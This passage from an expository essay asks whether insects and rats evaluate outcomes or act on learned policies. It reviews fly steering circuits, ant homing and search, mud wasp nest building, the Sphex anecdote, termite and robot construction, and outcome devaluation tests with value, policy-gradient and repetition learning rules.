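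Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, compare the circuit to a servomechanism, a device that keeps something pointed at a target by measuring how far off it is. One group of PFL3 cells drives right turns and the other drives left turns. Each group receives a copy of the heading, shifted by 67.5 degrees in opposite directions, and responds most when its shifted copy lines up with the goal. Let e be the heading minus the goal, in degrees clockwise. If each response is roughly the cosine of the remaining mismatch, then

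right response − left response = cos(e + 67.5°) − cos(e − 67.5°) ≈ −1.85 sin e

A fly facing 30 degrees to the left of its goal has e = −30°, so the difference is about +0.92 and the fly turns right. As it turns toward the goal, the difference shrinks to zero.

The formula also gives zero when the fly faces exactly the wrong way, because sin 180° is zero. Real flies turn fast in that position, and Westeinde and colleagues attribute this to another type of cell, PFL2, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. They gave PFL2 cells channels that the chemical ATP opens, then applied ATP. The flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been walking forward stepped backward. PFL2 seems to strengthen turning without setting its direction.

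The circuit contains a target representation and an error signal that sets the turn, so the fly doesn't need to work out what would happen if it turned left or right.

These recordings are limited evidence about ants because they come from flies, and because the flies were holding a bearing, which doesn't include distance. However, the central complex is similar across insects, and *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* (2026) treats its wiring as conserved enough to use in a model of ants.

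*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) shows that flies can also set a goal direction from memory. Flies that had wandered out of a plume of odor turned back to its edge, and before turning, their FC2 cells signaled the direction of that edge. Goal cells don't control all steering, though. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) traces the inputs to one neuron that helps to turn the fly. That neuron receives the signal from PFL3, but also smell and temperature signals that are tied to a stimulus rather than a stored goal.

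### Familiar views and search loops

Path integration accumulates errors, and in places with more to look at, ants also learn what the route looks like. They store views along the way and later move in the direction where the current view best matches a stored one. *CATER*, which presents a tracking method, tested how quickly ants learn this. Each ant made two trips back from a feeder. On the second, it was caught just before it entered the nest and returned to the feeder, by which time its home vector was almost zero. After some initial searching, all 14 ants retraced their route.

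Desert ants use views and the home vector together. The experimenters in Tunisia repeated their 60-meter displacements at a nest beside a low hill. Many of the displaced ants headed between the direction of their home vector and that of the hill. Of the 20 that had gone beyond 150 meters, 17 eventually found the nest, compared with only three at the nest without a hill.

Following views is more like search than following a vector is. An ant that stops, rotates, compares how well the view in each direction matches its memory, and takes the best match has generated candidates and chosen among them. But it chooses by how familiar each view is now, without needing to predict where any direction leads. It may not even need to compare directions. *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* presents evidence that a remembered view signals whether the goal lies to the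 left or right, and proposes that this signal shifts the goal heading in the central complex. If that is right, views correct the goal heading and the same steering circuit turns the ant toward it. *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* (2026) also models the scanning movements as a product of that circuit, joined to a second one that swings the insect left and right.

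If the vector runs out and the nest isn't there, the ant searches in loops that grow larger, heading off in a new direction each time and returning to the point where it expected the nest. In an hour an ant can walk more than a kilometer and cover about 10,000 square meters, with its loops still centered on that point. Ants also search more widely after longer trips, which makes sense because the vector is less reliable then. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* investigates this relationship.

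A computer model reproduces these loops using probabilities. It starts with a bell-shaped estimate of where the nest might be, lowers the estimate for places already searched, and heads for the most promising area. An ant that did this would be evaluating outcomes, because it would be comparing places by its chance of success there. But the model only has to match the ant's path, and a rule such as "go a little further each time, then return to zero" would make similar loops without any probabilities. The tracks alone don't show which method the ant uses.

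### Which vector to follow

The case for evaluation is stronger in how ants choose their destination. After a successful trip, an ant keeps the vector in long-term memory and can use it in reverse to return to the food. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, 4.5 and 5.7 meters from the nest and 45 degrees apart. The researchers then removed the first feeder and opened a new channel that led toward the second, 4.1 meters away. The ants had never walked this route and could see no landmarks. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side of the second feeder, and their search spread in that direction. Ants trained to only one feeder split 8 to 9 between the two sides.

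The ants' mistakes are also convincing evidence. The channel walls hid most of the sky, which distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The researchers calculated where the distorted compass would place the second feeder, and the ants' searches peaked nearer to that spot than to its true location.

To explain the switch, Voegeli and colleagues suggest that each stored vector has a weight. This weight may depend on how good the food at the site is, how far away the site is and how long ago the ant last visited. As the ant searches the first site without finding food, that site's weight falls until the ant follows the vector to the second site instead. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) show that a modest extension of the Stone model could store several vectors, choose among them and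 take shortcuts.

A weight like this would be a stored value, so an ant could evaluate destinations, choose one, and then travel there by error correction alone. But these weights are still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured them in an ant's brain.

### Learning to avoid a trap

Bad experiences can also change the route. Wystrach, Buehlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Aversive and Memory Trace Learning during Route Navigation in Desert Ants*, put a pit trap on a familiar route home. On the trip after their first fall, the ants turned away from the views they had seen shortly before it, and after a few experiences they settled into a new route around the pit. The views on the detour became attractive because they led to no fall. An ant in the pit can no longer see the views that came before it, so it has to link the fall to something it saw earlier. Psychologists call this kind of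 learning trace conditioning.

Wystrach and colleagues discuss how the mushroom bodies, a pair of learning centers in the insect brain, might combine the good and bad memories. That would mean the ant has circuits that register how events turn out and use the record to steer. Other results fit this idea:

- In one experiment the ants' hesitations increased with the time they had spent in captivity, roughly as its logarithm. So the aversion seems to come in degrees.
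- Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) made ants repeat a homeward route without letting them into the nest. On later trips the ants meandered more and stopped more often to scan, as though the familiar views had lost some of their pull.
- Bar, Marom and colleagues (2022), in *Desert Ants Learn to Avoid Pitfall Traps While Foraging*, found that ants also learn to avoid pits on the way to food, and that they adjust quickly when an experimenter adds or removes pits.

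Someone who counts stored values as evaluation should therefore say that a desert ant evaluates outcomes on a learned route, even if it doesn't on a bare salt pan. The ant's behavior doesn't seem to require forward evaluation, though. It avoids the pit only after falling in, and from then on a view that preceded the fall is enough to make it turn. *Resolving conflict between aversive and appetitive learning of views* (2023) found that ants of the Australian species *Myrmecia midas* partly carried their aversion over to trips with a different purpose. This is easier to explain if the ant attaches the bad value to the view than if it works out afresh what each trip will lead to.

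### Do insects have maps?

Biologists disagree about whether insects also have a cognitive map, a single representation of the places around the nest and how they relate. The dispute matters here because an animal with such a map would have a large part of a world model and could in principle compare routes before taking any.

The case for a map comes mainly from honeybees. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes bees that experimenters caught at a feeder, moved elsewhere within their home range and tracked by radar. Each bee first flew the vector that would have taken it home from the feeder, as a displaced ant does. It then searched for a while before flying several hundred meters straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, though it could see neither when it set off. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees remember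 the landscape as a network of places joined to compass directions.

The case against a map is that simpler parts can produce the same behavior. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial network from path integration and separate landmark memories, with no overall map to combine them. Researchers had long treated new shortcuts as the best evidence of a map, but Voegeli and colleagues found that ants guided only by vectors took them. They add that view matching can bring an insect home from a place it has never visited, since a distant panorama looks much the same from nearby points. Ants also fail in ways that a map should prevent. A homing ant that has learned separate outbound and return paths gets lost if placed on the outbound one, according to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*.

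Both sides could accept a test in which an insect that knows two feeding sites is carried from the nest to one of them before it has walked anywhere. Because its running total is zero, it could head directly for the other site only if seeing the first made it recall that site's coordinates. Voegeli and colleagues report negative results from preliminary trials with *Cataglyphis fortis*. But Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can store several vectors and recall them at a familiar location to get home, which they regard as a basic requirement for a map made of vectors. So the evidence against a map is stronger for desert ants than for bees.

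Even proof that the insect has a map would not show that it compares outcomes, because it might use the map only to look up a single direction. The most suggestive result on this point also comes from honeybees. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that how readily bees take a shortcut between feeders depends on how demanding the trip is. The bees might be comparing routes, but they could also be following a rule that responds to distance and angle.

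## Nest building by wasps and termites

A homing ant has an internal state that represents its destination. A nest is much more elaborate than a position, and the insect that builds one may have no internal state that represents the finished nest. The zoologist William Thorpe, however, suggested that wasps and birds compare the growing nest with an inherited image of how it should look. That image would be a target representation, and its mismatch with the nest would be an error signal.

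Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, tested this idea on an Australian *Paralastor* wasp. The wasp digs a hole about 8 centimeters long, lines it with mud, and spends about a day building a mud funnel over the entrance. The funnel rises, bends over and ends in a downward-facing bell. It seems to keep out parasitic wasps, which lose their grip on the smooth inner surface and fall out. The builder is big enough to reach past the bell. The wasp destroys the funnel after stocking the nest with paralyzed caterpillars and sealing it.

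### Five stages and their cues

| Stage | What the wasp builds | Cue that starts the stage |
|---|---|---|
| I | A straight stem, about 3 cm long | An open hole |
| II | A curve in the stem | The stem's height above the ground |
| III | A flange about 2 cm across | An opening tilted about 20° from horizontal |
| IV | A wider flange on the side nearest the stem | Probably the flange's proportions |
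| V | The sides of the bell, about 18 mm deep | Probably the flange's proportions |

Smith found direct evidence of the cues that start the curve and the flange. When a stem was about 20 millimeters high, Smith packed 15 millimeters of muddy soil around it, let the wasp build another 20 millimeters, and buried the base again. All four wasps kept building until their funnels were within 4 millimeters of the height they had reached before the experiment. In another test, Smith broke off three funnels and reattached them at a tilt, so that their openings were vertical. The wasps extended the curve until the opening was again about 20 degrees from horizontal, and only then returned to the flange.

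The wasps also coped well when Smith changed how much of the funnel was built. Twelve wasps rebuilt funnels that Smith had broken back to earlier stages, and one did so seven times in a row. Four others had barely started their funnels when Smith gave them nearly complete ones from other nests. Three finished the new funnel as if it were their own. The fourth wasp's new funnel half blocked the nest entrance, and the wasp destroyed the funnel and sealed the empty nest.

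Smith's explanation is that the wasp follows a simple procedure. Before adding each pellet of mud, the wasp checks for the cue that starts the next stage. If that cue is missing, it checks for the current stage's cue and carries on. If that is missing too, it inspects the whole nest until it finds one of the five cues, then resumes at the matching stage. Smith never saw *Paralastor* make these checks, but did see another mud wasp inspect its nest.

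The effect of a disturbance depends on its timing. Smith raised the soil around four more funnels, this time after the wasps had begun the curve. These wasps did not adjust. They built the bell where it would have gone at the old soil level, and it hit the soil before they could finish it. A wasp that compared its work with an image of a finished funnel should have noticed the problem at either stage.

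So the wasp seems to have something like an error signal for the stem's height, but only while building the stem. For the finished funnel, the experiments point to a direct policy.

### The second funnel

Smith also made holes in funnels. Four wasps patched holes in the bell. Another four had just finished the flange when Smith made a hole in the neck, and they filled it from the inside while holding the rim with their hind legs. The last four had almost completed their funnels when Smith made the same kind of hole. They examined the damage and spent long periods inside their nests. After delays of minutes to 20 hours, each began a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first.

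These wasps left the hole open because, with the bell in place, the neck was too far from the rim for them to reach. Another wasp, whose bell was unusually narrow, braced its legs against the inside and repaired the hole. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999), in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, retell the experiment with the hole made just after the flange stage and leave out the problem of reach. Their account makes the wasp look more mechanical than it was.

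The second funnel is still evidence against an inherited image. A funnel with a hole in its neck differs only slightly from a normal one, and every pellet the wasp adds to a second stem increases the difference. Smith suggests that the hole looked enough like a burrow entrance to restart the sequence from stage I.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a second funnel might also keep parasites out of the hole, so the result is stronger evidence against the wasp having an image of the nest's shape than against it having a goal such as a protected entrance. The bells that ran into the ground are harder to reconcile with that goal. Second, the five-stage chain doesn't explain why wasps patch ordinary holes, so Smith has to add separate repair routines that particular kinds of damage trigger.

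### The *Sphex* story

The best-known example of mechanical behavior in insects is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which Garrabrant used in discussing his conjecture. The wasp leaves a paralyzed cricket at the mouth of its burrow, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had made one wasp do this forty times.

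Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that cognitive scientists had repeated the anecdote far more confidently than the observations allow. They took it from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, and Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Wooldridge's apparent source was a 1931 book whose account continues, in the same paragraph, with an American wasp that stopped repeating itself. Wooldridge left that out. Fabre himself had found a second colony in which the wasps caught on. Keijzer collects the results of later trials as well:

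| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, first colony | Up to 40 repeats with no change |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, second colony | One wasp stopped after two or three trials, and its neighbors sooner or later did the same |
| Peckham and Peckham, around 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Stopped after four to seven repeats on each of three days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Stopped after up to 20 repeats |
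| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Stopped after three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden digger wasps | 12 repeated through all 15 trials, 10 broke the loop, 9 gave up or did not finish |

The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps go inside to turn around, and Brockmann thought that prey could easily get stuck if the wasp pulled it in without going inside first.

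When a wasp breaks the loop after four trials, its response may simply have weakened with repetition, so the change doesn't show that the wasp is thinking about results. Keijzer reports better evidence of flexibility from Baerends's work. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before restocking it. When Baerends used artificial plaster nests to change what the wasp found on these visits, it adjusted how many caterpillars it brought, for the rest of the day and even the next. The wasp must therefore remember something about what each nest needs, though it could do this without predicting what will happen to the larva.

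Teschner also described a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar kept sliding away. After six failures, the wasp gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the opening and held it in place with its legs while turning around. This could be a new solution, but the observation comes from a single animal.

### How termites build on each other's work

Three of Smith's wasps continued funnels that other wasps had started, because the cue for the next step was in the mud. Termites build whole mounds by responding to cues in earlier work in this way. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term "stigmergy" for this behavior in termites in 1959. According to *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, a mound can last for decades or centuries, and its structure regulates temperature, humidity and gases.

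Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe the traditional account of how termites build a pillar. Workers drop soil pellets at random, and each pellet carries a pheromone that encourages others to drop pellets nearby. Once a heap reaches a critical size, pellets accumulate on it faster and it grows into a pillar. If there are too few workers, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms.

The shape of a paper wasp comb can depend heavily on the builders' local preferences. The wasps add a cell much more readily where three walls already exist than where there are only two. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated builders that used the measured probabilities, 0.55 and 0.057, and got a round comb like the real ones. When they made the builders always add a cell at either kind of site, the comb came out lobed.

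The role of pheromone in termite building now looks doubtful, at least for the first steps. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, gave groups of 50 workers and 5 soldiers a moist clay disk, two small clay pillars and some loose pellets, without any pheromone. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and at the disk's edge.

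The tips were both the highest and the most sharply curved places, so the researchers replaced the pillars with a wall of even height. In 7 of 11 trials, the termites concentrated their pellets at the two ends of the wall's top edge, where the curvature was greatest. Water also evaporates fastest from sharply curved surfaces. To see where evaporation was fastest, the researchers wetted the same setup with salt water, without termites. Salt crusts formed where the termites had built, including the edge of the disk, which was almost flat but dried quickly.

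A termite could follow a rule as simple as dropping its pellet where the surface is losing water fastest. New pellets roughen the surface, which concentrates evaporation there, so termites would drop more there. Facchini and colleagues expect real nests to require more complex rules. Their experiments covered only early building by one species on clay that stayed wet, and biologists still disagree about which cues termites use.

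### Robots with a shared plan

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, started with a desired structure and looked for local rules that would produce it. Their system, TERMES, uses small robots that carry foam bricks and climb the structure as they build. The robots have no central controller and don't send each other building instructions.

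A user specifies the structure. Before building starts, a separate program called a compiler turns it into a map of the planned height of every site and the direction of travel between neighboring sites, and every robot gets a copy. The compiler has to search for these directions, and it backtracks whenever a choice creates a loop or a site that robots can't reach or leave. As with the controllers that engineers compute in advance, the heavy computation is done before the machine acts.

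Werfel and colleagues' supplementary materials give the robots' rule. A robot carrying a brick may add it to a site if:

- the site is below its planned height
- every site leading into it is either taller or finished
- every site it leads to is at the same height now, or will differ from it by more than one brick in the finished structure

The robot then steps forward and places the brick on the site it has just left.

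Suppose the plan is a row of three sites with heights 1, 2 and 1, and the first site already has its brick. The first robot puts a brick on the middle site. The second robot can't stack another there because the last site is still empty, so it fills the last site. The third robot can then finish the middle. If the second robot had stacked its brick, it would have created a drop of two bricks, and the robots can climb or descend only one. Werfel and colleagues worked this out when they designed the rule, and the robot doesn't predict it. They proved that any number of robots following the rule will complete any structure that compiles.

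Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) compares the robots to termites, none of which knows the overall state of the mound. The robots also lack information about the whole structure's current state, but they have a blueprint. If a user changes the blueprint but not the robots' rule, the same robots build something else. This is successful retargeting, so each robot has a target representation, and it uses the difference between planned and present height as an error signal. By contrast, the simulated canal diggers in *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) have no map of the canals they should produce.

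The robots handle added or missing bricks without any special response, as long as the changes are consistent with the building rules. They can't deal with misaligned bricks or another robot breaking down completely. In a hardware test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, but people had to reset it six times, once because it had fallen off.

### Natural selection as the evaluator

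A person chose what the TERMES robots would build and checked that the rules would work. Natural selection filled that role for the mud wasp, as it did for the plankton that rise and sink with the light. Wasps whose funnels kept out more parasites presumably left more descendants, so their building routine spread over many generations without any wasp comparing results.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that animals behave adaptively because past selection shaped their mechanisms and present conditions resemble past ones in the ways those mechanisms depend on. They call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers" in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. On this view, the wasp carries out a routine that helped its ancestors reproduce, without pursuing reproductive success.

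A chess program that searches computes scores for positions and uses them to choose moves. Smith's wasps gave no sign of computing how many offspring a funnel would bring, and they kept building bells that were about to hit the ground. This difference weakens a possible objection, that an organism maximizes fitness by carrying out routines just as a chess program finds good moves by carrying out instructions.

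Tooby and Cosmides's condition about past and present may also explain why the wasps could handle only some of Smith's disturbances. Funnels probably broke often enough in the past for selection to favor wasps that rebuilt them. The ground would rarely have risen by two centimeters while a wasp was halfway through building a curve. Smith didn't measure how often either happens in nature, so this explanation fits the experiments but is untested.

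## Rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want

The mud wasp inherits its building routine, but a rat in a box with a lever has to learn that pressing brings food. It may then press because it predicts the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger a press. While the food stays good, we can't tell which by watching. Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams developed the outcome devaluation test to separate the two cases.

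### How the test works

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted. One method is to let the rat eat some and then make it ill with lithium chloride. Another is to let it eat its fill of them just before the test.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts its presses.

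If the lever still delivered pellets in the last step, even a rat that had never predicted any food would soon press less, because it could learn that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat can press less from the start only if it evaluates the outcome before acting. It does this by combining two facts that it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

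Every rat presses less when a lever stops delivering food, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group. In Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), hungry rats worked for one type of food and received another type free. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. The groups therefore differed only in whether they had pressed the lever for the food they were now averse to. In two experiments, the experimental rats pressed less than the controls. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

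Satiety tests need a similar control, because a full rat might press less for any food. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, each rat had an hour of free access to the food it had worked for on one day and to ordinary chow on another, followed each time by three minutes with the lever. Another version, in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, offers two levers, one that used to deliver pellets and one that used to deliver sucrose solution. After an hour with one of these foods, the rat chooses between the levers for ten minutes, and the experimenters compute

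(presses for the valued food − presses for the devalued food) / (all presses)

A rat that presses 30 times for the food it still wants and 10 times for the food it no longer wants scores 0.5, while a rat that ignores the change scores about 0.

### What longer training does

Moderately trained rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes several experiments in which extensively trained rats kept pressing. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it declines when the rat stops wanting the food, and habitual if it doesn't. Under ordinary conditions habitual pressing works just as well, because the rat still gets its food.

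The amount of training does not reliably predict which rats will form habits. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity by the sixth. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* tested 44 rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. They still pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100, though sensitivity fell over time in some rats and rose in others. The reward schedule also matters. Rats form habits more readily when food becomes available at intervals, so that pressing faster produces little extra food, than when every press has the same chance of producing food.

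Habits have been even harder to produce in people. For years the only demonstration was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks. The experimenters then let each person eat their fill of one snack. The 15 people who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than the 16 who had trained for one day.

De Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to get a similar result. In their first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to cancel electric shocks to the left or right wrist. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shocks to one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percent, compared with 2 percent for the other wrist, and the extra practice made no significant difference.

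The signals in that experiment appeared on the left or right of a screen, so students could have ignored one side. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 72 people, using pictures in the middle of the screen and unpleasant noises instead of shocks. Some people had as many as 96 trials with each picture, spread over two days. Training again had no clear effect (p = 0.062), and the people with the most practice were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with half as much. The third experiment compared 32 with 160 repetitions in a game with coins, and the last two repeated the snack experiment from 2009. More practice did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

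A few hundred key presses may be too few to form a habit. Many of these tests also give people explicit instructions, which could help them stop and think. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) produced habits through longer training on a mobile app. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, although the researchers excluded about half the participants in one experiment and 30 percent in the next. Practice can therefore make human behavior less sensitive to outcomes, but not reliably.

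### Three rules that could produce a habit

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for devalued food must have learned to press in a way that doesn't depend on the food's current value. At least three learning rules work this way. Suppose the box contains a lever and a chain, and the rat has just pressed the lever. R is the reward that followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

The value rule keeps a number V for each action and moves it toward the latest reward:

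V ← V + α(R − V)

To choose, the rat compares the numbers. *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* models choices between two objects with a rule of this kind, which for the lever and the chain would be

P(lever) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V for lever − V for chain)))

where β sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice.

The policy-gradient rule has no number for how good pressing is. It keeps a preference θ, which fixes the probability of pressing, P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and adjusts it after a press by

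θ ← θ + αR(1 − P)

The factor 1 − P is the slope of log P with respect to θ. If the rat had pulled the chain instead, θ would have changed by −αRP. A reward therefore raises the probability of whatever the rat just did.

The repetition rule leaves reward out. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) proposed a rule of this kind in *Habits without values*. It keeps a strength H for each action, and after a press the lever's strength becomes

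H ← H + α(1 − H)

while the chain's strength shrinks toward zero.

| Rule | What the rat stores | Where reward enters | What happens when the rat acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | How well each action has turned out | In the error, R − V | It compares stored values |
| Policy-gradient | How strongly it leans toward each action | As a multiplier on each change | It follows its preferences and evaluates nothing |
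| Repetition | How often it has recently taken each action | Nowhere | It repeats what it has done most and evaluates nothing |

Suppose V, P and H all start at 0.5 for the lever, and α is 0.2. A good pellet counts as 1, no pellet as 0 and a sickening pellet as −1. A single press then has these effects:

| Number for the lever | After a good pellet | After no pellet | After a sickening pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
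| V | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| P | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For example, a good pellet raises V by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. It also raises θ from 0 to 0.1, which makes P about 0.525.

The rat isn't pressing the lever while it gets ill in another cage, so none of these numbers changes. Under all three rules, the rat therefore returns to the lever as eager as before and fails the test, as did the maze walker with stored numbers that set off for the pit.

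Psychologists disagree about which rule to call a "habit." *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the view that habits are stored action values. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that rewards alone drive the learning of these values, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes.

### Evidence for the repetition rule

The repetition rule can't learn a rewarding task by itself, since a rat that starts by choosing at random will only strengthen its random choices. It must be combined with a process that responds to rewards. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found signs of such a combination in seven data sets from 594 people. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three responses was right for each of several pictures.

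With only two or three pictures to remember, people avoided mistakes they had already made. With six, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included six. Late in learning, people in two datasets were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make a new one. The value rule can't easily explain this, because each mistake should lower the value of the wrong response. The best model combined a fast, short-lived memory, which used feedback, with a slow process that strengthened whatever response the person made, right or wrong.

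*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible mechanism in mice that used a sound to choose whether to go left or right for water. Dopamine is a chemical messenger best known for signaling the difference between expected and actual reward. But in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, its release followed the mouse's movements and didn't depend on the size of the reward. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced a familiar one. The difference 1 − H should behave the same way, since it is large when an action is unexpected.

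Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release there as mice made their choices after one kind of sound. Over the session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice. Shutting down neurons in the region had little effect early in training, but the effect grew as the mice became expert. The researchers' computer model never mastered the task through repetition learning alone, but it learned faster when repetition learning was added to reward learning. The researchers suggest that control passes from the reward-based system to the repetition system with practice, which would explain why overtrained animals ignore devaluation.

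### Does the brain store values?

The value rule is the only one of the three under which a habitual rat evaluates anything as it presses the lever. Many neuroscientists believe that brains compute values, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain doesn't normally choose by computing values. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item on a scale that covers every kind of good, so an orange and a car would each have a score.

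People can choose without such scores. Someone looking for an apartment might take the cheapest, and consider the neighborhood only if two cost about the same. Hayden and Niv point out that simple rules like this reproduce many quirks of human choice. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each option has a fixed place on one scale.

Hayden and Niv also doubt that these neurons encode value. Attention, the vigor of a movement and the identity of a food all tend to vary with value, so a neuron that tracks one of them will seem to track value. In a classic recording from 1999, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. A stricter test would check whether values add up. If neurons encode value, they should respond about the same to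 a new combination of two offers of 0.05 milliliters of juice as to one offer of 0.10. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

They suggest instead that animals learn policies directly. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses optimally, but nobody could recover the amounts of juice from what it has stored, as with the move-only chess table. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) make a similar case in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, reviewing behavior and brain recordings that policy-gradient models explain more simply than value-based ones.

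One of Hayden and Niv's best examples is an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the option that won less often in the first pair and the one that lost less often in the second, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair. Anyone comparing stored values should do the opposite. But that option had been the better choice in its original pair, so a learned preference for picking it would explain the mistake. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared a policy-gradient model with a value model that had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the policy-gradient model fitted the behavior of nine mice significantly better.

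Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient learning still depends on value. When a lever delivers food at once, the horizon is a single decision and R is the reward for that press. In a longer task, R has to be the total reward from that action onward, usually with later rewards counting for less, because a learner that used only the immediate reward would generally end up with a worse policy. That total is an estimate of the action's value, even though the learner discards it after the update, and the same is true of networks trained by reward.

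This reply is correct about learning, but on its own account a policy-gradient agent doesn't need values to act. Hayden and Niv similarly separate learning from acting. They favor the actor-critic model, in which one part stores values for situations and uses them to train another part, which chooses the actions. A brain built this way would store values but not consult them when choosing.

### Recordings in defense of value

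Those who think the brain chooses by computing values have causal evidence as well as correlations. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes separate groups of orbitofrontal cells that encode the value of each offer, the juice chosen and the value of that juice, which together cover both the input and the output of a choice. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, electrical stimulation experiments show that the offer values in this region causally affect choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region also helps to compare those values.

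Some of these neurons behave as the devaluation test would require if they were evaluating future outcomes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reviews recordings in which cells responded to the odor associated with a juice, and responded less after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. However, a drop in attention could produce the same change.

Experiments that damage or silence the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from silencing one part of it. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly. They think it represents the structure of a task, which the animal can use to predict outcomes and their value.

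A result from rats fits that view. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues describe teaching rats that one neutral cue came before another, then pairing the second cue with reward. When the first cue returned, dopamine release in one region reflected the value the rats could infer from the two lessons, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex supported this. The rats had never received a reward after the first cue, so a value learned only from rewards that followed it can't explain the response.

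The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that the orbitofrontal signals influence choice rather than merely result from it, but they don't show that the signals use a common scale. A rat may not need a common scale to pass the devaluation test. If it predicts a pellet and is put off by that prediction, it has evaluated the outcome, even if its brain can't compare the value of the pellet with that of a drink of water.

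### What a failed test rules out

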